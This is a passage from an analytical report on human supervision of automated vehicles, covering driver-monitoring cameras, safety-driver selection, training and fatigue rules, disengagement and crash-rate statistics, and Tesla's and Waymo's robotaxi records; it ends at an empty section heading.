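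Even a strict limit on glances away from the road ensures only that drivers look ahead, and in the Volvo experiments by Victor and colleagues that was often not enough. To distinguish attention from compliance, a study could randomly assign drivers to different kinds of alert, let them get used to the car for several weeks, and then measure how quickly they responded to an unexpected hazard. Counting alerts is not enough, because the number can fall either because drivers have become more attentive or because they have learned when the alerts come.

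### Looking without understanding

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. This is ETSC's main objection to hands-off driving, since a driver who is looking towards the road may not be ready to act.

The Volvo results suggest that gaze monitoring could leave a large part of the problem unsolved. About 15 of the 21 people who hit the obstacle looked ahead throughout the last five seconds, so even a perfect gaze monitor would not have warned them during that time.

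Better software could check whether a driver has looked at a particular hazard rather than at the road in general. If the camera shows that she has not looked towards a cyclist on the left, the car could warn her. This works only for hazards that the car has detected, so it would not help in a silent failure, when the software does not recognise the hazard. A separate crash-avoidance system with its own sensors might detect a van that the driving software has misclassified, but at that point braking would make at least as much sense as warning the driver.

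Monitoring prevents some crashes, because a driver who is reading a phone cannot respond to a hazard. It can also detect a driver who has fallen asleep, who could not intervene however well they understood the system. But a manufacturer cannot treat evidence that its customers watch the road as proof that they will step in when the car makes a mistake.

### Cameras, privacy and test fleets

A camera that constantly watches a driver's face may also record her passengers, her phone calls and her state of health. Insurers, employers, police or a former spouse's lawyer might want the recordings. They could also be misused. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' car cameras with one another.

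The main reply to privacy objections is that the car can process the images and discard them. The EU's distraction-warning rule takes this approach. The system must not identify anyone from their face. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must do so within a closed loop. A driver who still objects can switch the warning off. An owner who objects to monitoring during partial automation can drive by hand, so her consent means more than it would if she had to accept the camera to drive at all.

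Discarding the images, however, can deprive crash investigators of evidence. The NTSB learned about the phone in the Philadelphia crash from a photograph taken by the same camera whose software had recorded the driver as attentive. If the car had kept only the software's classification, investigators would have had much less reason to doubt it. Keeping a few seconds of images when an airbag deploys, with strict limits on who can see them, would preserve most of that evidence without recording every trip.

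A testing company needs to keep more driver-monitoring data than a consumer car does. Its camera can alert the safety driver, as a consumer car's does, and also notify a manager who can take the driver off the road. Managers can review the video with drivers to coach them, and compare alerts across a shift to see when attention starts to fall. Uber had cameras in its cars before the Tempe crash, but they did little good because supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

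Safety drivers can't refuse the camera and keep the job, so their consent counts for less than an owner's. The better justification for recording them is that they are paid to protect other road users, who have not agreed to the risk, from an unfinished machine. That supports recording safety drivers while they supervise the car, but it doesn't support recording their breaks or using the footage for unrelated discipline. A company that dismisses drivers for every alert will also give them a strong reason to learn what the camera fails to detect.

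## Choosing, training and scheduling safety drivers

A camera can show that a safety driver has looked away, but whether drivers know what to look for and when to brake depends on whom the company hires, what they practise and how long they sit in the car. *Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight Procedures* (AVSC, 2019) covers all three. "Fallback test driver" is the industry's term for a safety driver. The members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) develop self-driving vehicles, and following its advice is voluntary.

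### Choosing people who can watch

AVSC makes the safety driver responsible for anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle when one happens. Candidates should have at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic offence in the last three years. They take a drug test and a driving test, and a recent felony disqualifies them. Interviews and questionnaires are then used to identify people who like new technology but are "not naively confident" about it.

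Apart from the interviews, these checks mostly identify careful, law-abiding drivers, who are not necessarily good supervisors. A good driver prevents most trouble by slowing before a bend or leaving a bigger gap, and she feels the result through the wheel and pedals. A supervisor has to leave the controls alone while the car takes the bend a little faster than she would, and decide whether that is a difference in style or a mistake. She may do this for two hours without touching anything. A clean driving record is weak evidence that an applicant can supervise this way, because few applicants have ever had to do it.

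AVSC also offers no evidence that interview answers predict who will catch errors. A company could ask candidates to supervise automated driving in a simulator for an hour or two and introduce a fault near the end. A single fault wouldn't reliably distinguish good candidates from bad ones, since even attentive people miss some, but the exercise would resemble the job more than an ordinary driving test does.

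### From the classroom to the road

Under AVSC's scheme, trainees start with manual driving. They study traffic law and vehicle handling in a classroom, practise hard stops and evasive manoeuvres on a closed course, and then drive in the kind of traffic where the company will test. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before they start on the automated system.

The next classroom stage covers each sensor's strengths and weaknesses, how to switch the system on and off, and how to tell whether it is on. Back on the closed course, actors walk or drive through scripted scenes while the trainee watches the system respond. The instructors already know how it will respond in these scenes, so she learns how the system normally behaves.

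The next step is fault injection, in which instructors make the system fail, or put it in a situation it can't handle, so that the trainee has to step in. For instance, they might block the command that would slow the car for a foam van. Trainees also supervise the car while the system is degraded, to learn how this affects the way the car moves. AVSC allows simulators for faults that could hurt someone even on a closed course, though a simulator cannot fully reproduce the feel of a car.

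Trainees must pass another written test and a closed-course assessment before they go out on public roads, where they may start as co-drivers or observers. Experienced staff then check the trainees' work in increasingly difficult traffic.

### What injected faults teach

Fault injection gives drivers practice at deciding that the machine is not going to act, a skill that ordinary driving never exercises. Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph towards the van. Hard braking has to begin about 1.4 seconds before impact. If the driver needs 0.8 seconds to get the brakes working, she has to start moving her foot 2.2 seconds before impact, when the van is 45 metres away. If the software normally begins to slow the car four seconds before impact, she has 1.8 seconds to notice that it hasn't and decide that it won't. A lecture can explain this, but she is more likely to act in time if she has practised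 it repeatedly.

The same calculation shows why a software change calls for retraining. Suppose an update makes the car brake at three seconds instead of four. The driver then has only 0.8 seconds to notice and decide, and if she waits as long as she used to, she will hit the van. AVSC recommends that managers brief crews at least once a day on software changes since their last test, known limitations, the route and the weather. But a driver can learn from a briefing that the braking point has moved and still wait as long as before out of habit. AVSC also recommends periodic written tests on the current version and refresher courses that include injected faults, but it doesn't say how often to hold the refreshers or how large an update has to be before drivers return to the track.

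In the takeover studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues, drivers responded a second sooner on their second takeover, which gives some support for practice. But a trainee on a closed course knows that faults are coming and may meet one every few minutes, while on the road she might wait weeks. AVSC recommends frequent, random tests of trainees' responses to make them more aware of their own attention, but it rules out fault injection on public roads. A company therefore has to bring drivers back to the track to check whether they have retained their training after a month of uneventful driving.

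AVSC requires trainees to pass but sets no pass mark. If a company injects ten faults and a trainee catches them all, her true miss rate could still be nearly 30% by the usual statistical rule. If 30 trainees each catch all ten, the company can be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 such faults on average, at least when they are expecting faults. A test of this size is therefore better evidence that the course works than that any particular graduate is ready.

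A test driver's qualification could soon be recognized outside the company that trained her. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets up an endorsement that individual test drivers can earn from certified examiners and that employers can ask for when they hire.

### What the guidance and the law require

SAE International's main guidance on testing prototypes is J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It applies to prototypes designed for Levels 3 to 5 with a safety driver on board, and does not cover remote driving. It covers training, workload, route selection, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and what to do after an incident. In the 2020 revision, SAE International added material from AVSC's document and promoted J3018 from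 an "Information Report" to a "Recommended Practice". It remains voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

The British counterpart to J3018 is PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (British Standards Institution, 2021), which is also guidance. It covers selection, training, skills tests and refreshers, and makes the organisation running the trial responsible for keeping its operators' skills up to date. Unlike J3018, it also covers operators who stand outside the vehicle, provided they keep it in sight.

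California's rules are binding. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised a new version on 28 April 2026 that opened testing to heavy trucks for the first time. The table compares the test-driver sections of the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with AVSC's recommendations.

| | AVSC (voluntary) | California (binding) |
|---|---|---|
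| Driving record | No serious moving violation in three years | Licensed for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Drug tests | Before hiring, then at random or on suspicion | Heavy vehicles only |
| Training | Classroom, closed course with injected faults, supervised road work | Instruction on the system, partly behind the wheel with an experienced driver; defensive driving, with practice at recovering from hazards |
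| Proof of competence | Written and practical tests | The company certifies that the driver is competent and has completed its course |
| Breaks | 15 minutes every two hours | Truck drivers' hours-of-service rules, for heavy vehicles only |
| Camera or other monitoring | Recommended | Not specified |
| Second person | Recommended in early testing | Not specified |

California has strict rules about who may work as a safety driver but is much less specific about what they must learn. A company has to match its training to the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology, and give the DMV an outline of the course. It must now also report material changes to the course within ten business days, a requirement that was not in the 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations. But the rule doesn't mention fault injection or a pass mark, so a company could meet it with a fairly thin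 course, depending on how closely the DMV reads the outline.

A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue, but the test-driver sections contain no such requirement for the person in the car, who may have to react within a second or two after hours of watching. The DMV can still raise fatigue through the safety case that every applicant must now submit, because it has to cover operational safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is not unreasonably dangerous.

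Outside auditors can check whether a company follows voluntary guidance. AVSC reported in December 2021 that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, had audited how Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit of procedures can show that a company trains its drivers as it claims to, but showing that those drivers catch errors would require performance data.

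### Hours and breaks

AVSC's 15-minute break after two hours lets drivers rest for 11% of their time, whereas Norman Mackworth's subjects kept up their performance by resting for half of theirs. The two-hour figure is a judgement about what is practical, and AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It tells companies to set a maximum working day and points them to federal limits in other jobs, which range from eight or nine hours of flying for pilots to 12 hours for train crews. Uber's limit after the Tempe crash was four hours.

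*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) goes much further. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, who include Trent Victor of the Volvo track experiments, recommend 20 measures to use before, during and after a drive. They also report that in Google's 2012–13 trial on its own employees, 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes contained careless behaviour, compared with 11% of sessions under 15 minutes. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a longer drive leaves more time for a lapse. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45, a constant risk per minute would already raise the share from 11% to about 41%. The rest suggests that people became more careless as a drive went on, unless the more careless employees also had longer commutes.

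Waymo's framework adds flexible breaks to the fixed ones. Drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume work, and those who choose six, "some signs of sleepiness", are prompted to consider an extra break and then repeat the survey. Cameras monitor drivers for drooping eyelids and similar signs, and trained reviewers elsewhere watch the video. The reviewers aren't told whether the software has already flagged the driver, so that this doesn't influence their assessment. Favaro and colleagues combine several methods partly because, as they acknowledge, earlier research found problems with rating sleepiness by eye.

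When start times have to change, the framework recommends moving them later rather than earlier. A driver going from a 6 a.m. start to a 10 a.m. start would begin at 8 a.m. on the day in between. Sleep research supports this, but it concerns shift work in general.

### Keeping a bored driver alert

The framework also gives drivers something to do. They can comment on the car's driving or label what they see. If they have done nothing for a while, the car plays a spoken question about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. They may ignore it if the road needs their attention. If they don't answer, the car plays another question, and missing that one too can lead to a call from support staff or a live review of the video.

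Favaro and colleagues report that experiments have found such tasks improve alertness and driving, but only briefly, so the software repeats them when the drive becomes monotonous. A reasonable objection is that the tasks could make supervision worse. In the flight-simulator experiments on complacency, people neglected the automation precisely when they had other work to do, and a quiz adds to the load if supervising is already demanding. Waymo tries to avoid this by asking only when little else is happening. But the software estimates how busy the driver is partly from how long she has gone without pressing or saying anything, so a driver who is silently watching a cyclist wobble may look idle. A correct answer also shows only that she is awake, when it would be more useful to know whether she would have caught an error.

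One of Waymo's measures deals with confusion over who is driving. A safety driver can switch the system off by accident, for example by knocking the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. An alert sounds, but a tired driver may miss it, leaving nobody driving. If she doesn't use the controls in a way that suggests she has noticed, the software gives a second alert and may also notify support staff. It can skip the second alert in an emergency, when it would only distract her.

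Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these measures comes from tasks other than monitoring advanced automation, and that many of the measures still need to be validated for such monitoring. Their paper is a proposal based on the company's experience and does not compare how many errors drivers miss with and without the measures.

### What a second person adds

AVSC recommends two people in the car during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while a colleague takes notes and watches the system's status. Uber brought its second operator back after the Tempe crash.

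Waymo found that having a second person in the vehicle was a weak defence against fatigue. The second person faces forward, can't see the driver's face properly, and may be busy with other work. A colleague with nothing to do except watch the driver gets bored as well. In the company's discussions with its drivers, some were proud of not looking tired in front of a colleague, or were reluctant to report someone they liked. They also timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Drivers took less responsibility for noticing their own tiredness because they assumed the colleague would mention it.

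These are Waymo's observations of its own workforce, and the company saves money when one person can do the job. They don't contradict the case for a second person to take notes or help watch the road. Waymo itself starts new drivers in pairs and lets them work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software releases.

Favaro and colleagues also object to guidance that allows less specialised training for drivers of late-stage prototypes, and they cite J3018 as an example. Drivers of a mature system may need to know less about its quirks, but they have less to do and so find it harder to stay alert. Koopman and Osyk similarly worry that supervision gets worse as errors become rare. As the software improves, it would make sense to spend fewer training hours on known faults and more on vigilance.

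### The job from the driver's side

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers about supervising imperfect vehicles in real traffic, a job for which companies recruit experienced drivers. The interviews covered how drivers cope with defective algorithms and how they revise their view of the car as they work with it. The researchers conclude that safety drivers, as front-line workers, are forced to take risks that have built up in the industry. Interviews can reveal pressures that a training manual leaves out, but interviews with 26 people can't establish how common a problem is or how it affects the number of errors drivers miss.

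Fear of blame is one such pressure. Rafaela Vasquez was convicted of a crime after the Tempe crash and Uber was not, and any safety driver who follows the industry knows it. The fear might keep some drivers watching, but it also gives them a reason to hide near misses that the engineers need to hear about. AVSC wants crews to share safety concerns openly and to record every unplanned intervention and its outcome after each trip, but this works only if the record doesn't count against them.

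If a manager treats few disengagements as a sign of a good driver, or of good software when a deadline is approaching, drivers will learn to wait a little longer before taking over. In the example of the van at 45 mph, one extra second may use up more than half of the time the driver has to decide. A company can reduce the pressure by promising not to penalise needless takeovers, but it still has to coach the few drivers whose abrupt braking endangers the traffic behind.

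Pay can also discourage drivers from admitting that they are tired. AVSC points out that American law counts rest breaks of up to about 20 minutes as paid working time, but an hourly worker sent home for being tired may lose the rest of the day's wages. Waymo's framework suggests giving tired drivers other work away from the road, and it keeps the sleepiness survey out of performance reviews so that nobody gains by claiming to be alert. Drivers whose fatigue keeps recurring can still eventually lose permission to operate the cars, which is a sensible safety rule but gives them a reason to understate their sleepiness. Waymo's drivers work for contractors, which decide how to apply much of the framework.

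Some operators do more than supervise. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has studied field operators who take control of the car when necessary, give roadside support and help passengers. It proposes changes to their working conditions and job design. Because TaskUs has a commercial interest in the subject, its study is a better guide to what the work involves than to how well outsourcing it works.

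### What owners learn, and from whom

Buyers of partial automation get a manual, some on-screen prompts and perhaps a video or a few minutes with a salesperson. They learn the rest by driving or from each other. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, describes active communities of Tesla owners who discuss software updates and driving habits. A testing company's daily briefing covers roughly the same topics, but the owners have no one to check that the advice is right.

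*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) looks at owners' "folk theories", their informal explanations of how the system works. It is based on interviews with 16 people who had owned their cars for at least six months, long enough to have met some unusual situations. The participant table lists one Chevrolet Bolt owner's system as "Autopilot", which is a Tesla product, though the mistake may not have been hers. Both samples are small and came largely from online groups, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

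A folk theory can be useful. An owner who blames low sun for her car's errors will take over at sunset, even if the real cause is something else. The dangerous theories are those that months of experience seem to confirm, such as the belief that a Ford will stop for a stationary car at any speed.

### Whether training owners works

The Volvo experiments give little reason to expect much from a short course. The crash rate was 31% among people who had read a manual and 27% among those who had taken a class. With so few people, the true difference could be 25 percentage points larger or smaller, and the two groups came from separate experiments, not from random assignment. The class may have helped somewhat, but many people who took it still crashed.

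Knowing about a specific fault did not reliably help either. In the simulator study of false emergency braking, at least nine of the 16 drivers who had received an explanation still failed to override the brakes.

Google gave its employees two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. Favaro and colleagues report that every participant had shown clear inattention by the end of the trial, and that the effect of longer drives was evident within two weeks. This is the best evidence here on whether the benefits of training last, and it is discouraging. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have delayed the decline or made it less severe.

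None of these courses gave owners the training AVSC prescribes for professionals: repeated practice at taking control when the car fails without warning. The strongest argument for compulsory training is that owners do nearly the same job as professionals, and nobody has shown such practice to be useless for owners. A driver who has felt the car carry on towards a foam van has better grounds for distrusting it than one who has only read a warning in the manual. Training could also correct false beliefs, such as the one about stopped cars at high speed. Other people on the road bear part of the risk, so the choice isn't only the owner's.

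Requiring owners to train with an instructor raises practical problems. An instructor who taught four owners a day for 220 days a year would train 880 of them, so a million new owners a year would need more than 1,100 instructors, along with cars and tracks. The requirement would also have to cover second-hand buyers, renters and everyone else in the household who drives the car, and an overnight software update could make part of the course wrong. Online lessons would be cheap, but they resemble the manuals and classes that have done poorly so far.

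Training might also do harm. Owners with a certificate may feel safe using the system more often or in worse weather, and a small gain in skill would not make up for a large increase in exposure. A manufacturer could also cite the certificate after a crash to argue that the owner knew what to do, even though the better remedy was to keep emergency braking switched on or to stop the system from working at 25 mph over the limit.

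A trial could settle much of this before any government made training compulsory. A manufacturer could offer a random half of its new buyers a track session with injected faults, then invite both halves back after six months for a drive that ends in an unannounced failure. It would also need to compare how much and where each group had used the system during those months. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for telling owners about specific limits, such as the speed above which the car ignores stationary vehicles, is much stronger than the case for making them take a course.

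## Road testing with a safety driver, and deciding when to remove one

Testing automatic emergency braking mostly means testing the car. Engineers move a dummy across a track at a set speed and check whether the car brakes, and they can repeat the run. Companies also test automated driving systems on tracks, but they take them onto public roads partly to find errors that nobody thought to test for. Until engineers have found and fixed those errors, a safety driver has to stop them from hurting anyone. Other road users' safety depends on both the software and the safety driver, so the company needs an argument that the two together are safe enough.

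### A safety argument for the pair

The company can begin by listing the kinds of error it expects the software to make. For each kind, it estimates how often it occurs, how long the driver has to respond, how often she fails to correct it, and how often a separate emergency-braking system then also fails. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Error | Errors per million miles | Time to respond | Share the driver misses | Share of those that backup braking also misses | Left uncorrected per million miles |
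|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't slow for a stopped vehicle | 100 | 2.5 s | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't yield to a pedestrian | 10 | 1.5 s | 1 in 20 | 3 in 4 | 0.4 |
| Drifts towards oncoming traffic | 20 | 1.0 s | 1 in 10 | All | 2.0 |
| Total | 130 | | | | 2.9 |

Drifting makes up only about 15% of the software's errors but about 70% of the errors that nobody corrects, because the driver has little time to react and emergency braking doesn't steer. The company could cut uncorrected errors from 2.9 to 0.9 by keeping its cars on roads with a central barrier until it has fixed the steering. A single average for all errors would not show this.

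Lower speeds give the safety driver more time to react. If a hazard comes into view 50 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 45 mph has about 1.1 seconds to notice it, decide to act and get the brakes working in time for hard braking to stop the car before the hazard. At 25 mph, the driver has about 3.7 seconds.

The evidence for the columns varies in quality. Engineers can measure the time available fairly well by replaying sensor logs. They can estimate error rates from simulation and earlier driving, though each software release may bring new errors. The driver's miss rate is the hardest to establish, because track tests with injected faults measure drivers who expect one.

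Multiplying across a row also assumes that the driver and the backup fail for unrelated reasons. A pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for the software, the driver and the emergency braking to detect. If the driver missed a quarter of such errors and the backup missed all of those, the second row would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 and the total to 5.0. Giving the backup its own sensors helps, unless darkness prevents both sets from detecting the pedestrian.

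California now asks companies for part of this argument. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules it adopted in April 2026, requires a company to test first under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. The safety case covers more of the argument, but none of its 14 listed elements covers how often safety drivers miss errors, and the element on the operational design domain applies only to driverless testing and deployment. A company could therefore write little in its safety case about the driver's measured performance or the limits on speed and route, both of which matter a great deal for a supervised car.

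### What a disengagement shows

For about a decade, companies testing in California reported their disengagements to the state every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. The ranking was misleading. In the table, two hypothetical companies each drive a million miles with equally good software.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 100 | 100 |
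| Errors the driver corrects | 99 | 90 |
| Needless takeovers | 401 | 10 |
| Disengagements | 500 | 100 |
| Errors nobody corrects | 1 | 10 |

Company B drives five times as far per disengagement as Company A, but its safety drivers leave ten times as many errors uncorrected. They may be less attentive, or their managers may have told them to wait longer before taking over. A company would also drive farther per disengagement if it tested on easier roads or if its software rarely handed back control by itself.

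Disengagements are more useful to the company running the tests. If the routes and the drivers' instructions stay the same, a sudden rise in disengagements after an update is a good reason to look for a fault. Each takeover also marks a few seconds of driving worth examining.

California's new rules drop the old reports on test drivers' interventions. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that those reports covered precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when the driver responds to a system failure that affects the driving task. They must also report hard braking, miles travelled and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department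 is phasing in some provisions over several months.

The narrower report leaves out a lot of noise, but it may also leave out errors that matter. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A broken camera clearly qualifies. The definition is harder to apply when every component works as designed but the software mistakes a stopped van for a roadside object and the driver brakes. One company might call that a malfunction, while another might call it a precautionary takeover and leave it out. The department can ask for more information about an incident only if it already knows the incident happened.

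### Replaying the drive without the takeover

To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers run a counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. They reconstruct the scene from the sensor logs, restart it just before the takeover and let the software keep driving while a model controls the other road users. If the simulated car hits something, the engineers estimate how badly people would have been hurt.

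Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when a car doing 10 m/s pulls into its lane 12 metres ahead. The safety driver brakes immediately. In the simulation, the software starts braking 1.5 seconds later, at 3 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by

5 × 1.5 + 5²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 4.2 = 11.7 metres

and the test car misses it by about 30 centimetres. The result changes if the other driver does something different a second after pulling in.

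| What the other driver does | Result without the takeover |
|---|---|
| Keeps a steady speed | No contact; closest gap 0.3 m |
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² | No contact; closest gap 2.1 m |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | Contact, with a speed difference of 3.6 m/s (8 mph) |

Engineers can't tell from the logs which assumption about the other driver is right. The logs record what she did after the test car braked, but she might have acted differently if it had kept coming. If engineers assume that 10% of drivers in her position would not have braked, they will predict 10 crashes from 100 such takeovers. If they assume 30%, they will predict 30. Both assumptions could be reasonable, so the prediction can triple without any change in the software.

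The software's own response is easier to model accurately, because engineers can run the actual code. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the software responds to the other car's braking by braking at 3 m/s². At 6 m/s², it would have avoided contact in the third row as well.

Most of a company's safety record can come from simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all driven with a safety driver. Of these, 18 happened and 29 were simulated. Including the simulated contacts made the report much more informative, but outsiders had to trust Waymo's model of how other people drive.

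A company using this method should therefore publish results under a range of assumptions about other road users. It should also check the model against cases where the safety driver took over too late, because engineers know what happened in those cases when the test car kept going.

### Why a clean supervised record is not enough

Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles without a crash while its safety drivers correct 100 dangerous errors. If one in ten of those errors would have led to a crash, the software driving alone would have crashed ten times. The crash-free record therefore reflects the software and the safety drivers together. To estimate how safe the software is on its own, the company has to simulate what would have happened without each takeover.

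Mileage alone also can't show whether a fleet's rate of fatal crashes is low enough to remove its safety drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that.

The safety driver also does things that a simulation of her takeovers may leave out. She moves a stuck car out of traffic, talks to a police officer and notices that a passenger is ill. When the company removes her, it needs other ways to do each of these things.

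Waymo bases its decision to remove the safety driver on several kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2025) describes 12 criteria for approving a software release, including how well the car avoids collisions that other people start, a collision rate predicted from simulation, the risk of severe injury, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Success on one criterion does not excuse failure on another, which matters because a low average crash rate can hide a serious weakness in one situation.

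In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. The company made a similar comparison after a crash in January 2026, when one of its driverless cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said its model of an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That supports the claim that the car braked quickly. But the comparison assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph, and a careful driver passing a double-parked SUV near a school might have been going more slowly.

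The best evidence that software can drive without a safety driver comes from cars that already operate without one. On its safety page, Waymo compared 127 million driverless miles, driven up to September 2025, with human driving in the same cities. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to estimate the human crash rates, but small errors in those estimates could not explain such large differences. The cars had no safety driver who could have prevented crashes, although Waymo's staff could still advise them remotely.

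Even this record did not rule out specific weaknesses. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because their software could make them hit chains, gates and other barriers.

A developer removing its first safety driver has no record of driverless operation, so it has to rely on predictions. It can limit the damage if they are wrong by starting with a few cars on slow, familiar roads. Before adding faster roads, it can compare the predicted and actual rates of minor contacts, since serious crashes are too rare to provide an early check.

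### Tesla's robotaxis and their monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Ys. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* describes how Tesla put an employee, whom it calls a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor had a "kill switch", according to TechSpot. From September 2025, Tesla put the monitor in the driver's seat on trips that used a highway.

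A stop control is useful when the car fails to brake for something, but less so when it steers the wrong way. CBS News reports that within weeks of Tesla's robotaxi launch, NHTSA asked the company about videos of the cars braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road. A safety driver could steer back to the correct side. A monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car, but that may leave it facing oncoming traffic. Otherwise, the monitor has to reach across for the wheel or hope that the software corrects itself.

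Tesla began running some cars without a monitor on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an analyst's blog. The service reached Dallas and Houston in April. In May, WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reported that Tesla had fewer than 100 robotaxis and that fewer than half appeared to run without a monitor.

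On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its purpose-built Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so nobody can act as a conventional safety driver in them. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. Tesla also runs Cybercabs with steering wheels and brake pedals under human supervision. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts four crashes involving the supervised cars and four involving the driverless version.

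For almost a year, Tesla withheld the description of every robotaxi crash it reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order. In May 2026 it released descriptions of all 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Other drivers caused most of them by hitting the Tesla from behind or from the side, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), and a safety monitor can do little to prevent such crashes.

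Even when another driver causes a crash, the software's behavior may have contributed. In one case, an SUV ran into the back of a robotaxi that was moving through a right-turn lane at 2 mph, and the monitor later sought medical attention. Electrek asks whether excessive caution makes the cars more likely to be hit, but one crash isn't enough to tell.

In other cases the robotaxi clearly made the mistake. In September 2025, one with a monitor and a passenger aboard turned into an Austin parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Another did the same at 5 mph in Dallas in May 2026. Chains like these are the kind of obstacle that led to Waymo's recall.

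By late November 2026, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Each group included a crash that sent someone to hospital. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The causes also varied. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reports that Tesla's filings from mid-June to mid-July contained two driverless crashes, and in both another driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

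### Crashes per mile

Turning these counts into rates requires mileage, and the published figures disagree.

| Crashes | Period | Miles used | Where the mileage comes from | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | July to November 2025 | 500,000 | Jacobs | About 55,000 |
| 9 | The same | 700,000 | Paid miles through November, reported by Fortune | About 78,000 |
| 14 | To mid-January 2026 | 800,000 | An estimate reported by Fortune | About 57,000 |
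| 24, all driverless | To September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Motorhead, which cites no source for it | About 83,000 |

The same nine crashes give two quite different rates. Some of them happened while the cars were driving between passengers. Paid miles may also leave out that driving, which would make the cars look more dangerous than they were.

The crash rate was lower after the monitors left, but these figures don't show that the cars became safer. Even if the mileages are exact, chance means that 14 crashes in 800,000 miles could reflect a true rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. For 24 crashes in two million miles, the range is one per 56,000 to one per 130,000. The ranges overlap, and the software, the cities and the hours of service also changed.

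Fortune (2026) compares the robotaxis' rate of one crash per 57,000 miles with Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. By that comparison, the robotaxis would crash four times as often. For human drivers, Jacobs uses one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But the robotaxi reports include contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, which few human drivers would report. A fair comparison would use the same streets and the same minimum severity, and count every mile.

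Tesla itself describes its robotaxis too favorably. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that the company's head of AI told investors its robotaxis had an "impeccable safety record". Soon afterwards, a passenger filmed a driverless car in Austin creeping forward, backing up and then driving through a row of plastic posts.

Crash reports also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos. That is too little evidence to establish how often the robotaxis speed in these zones, but Tesla could find out from its own logs.

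### Driving from a distance

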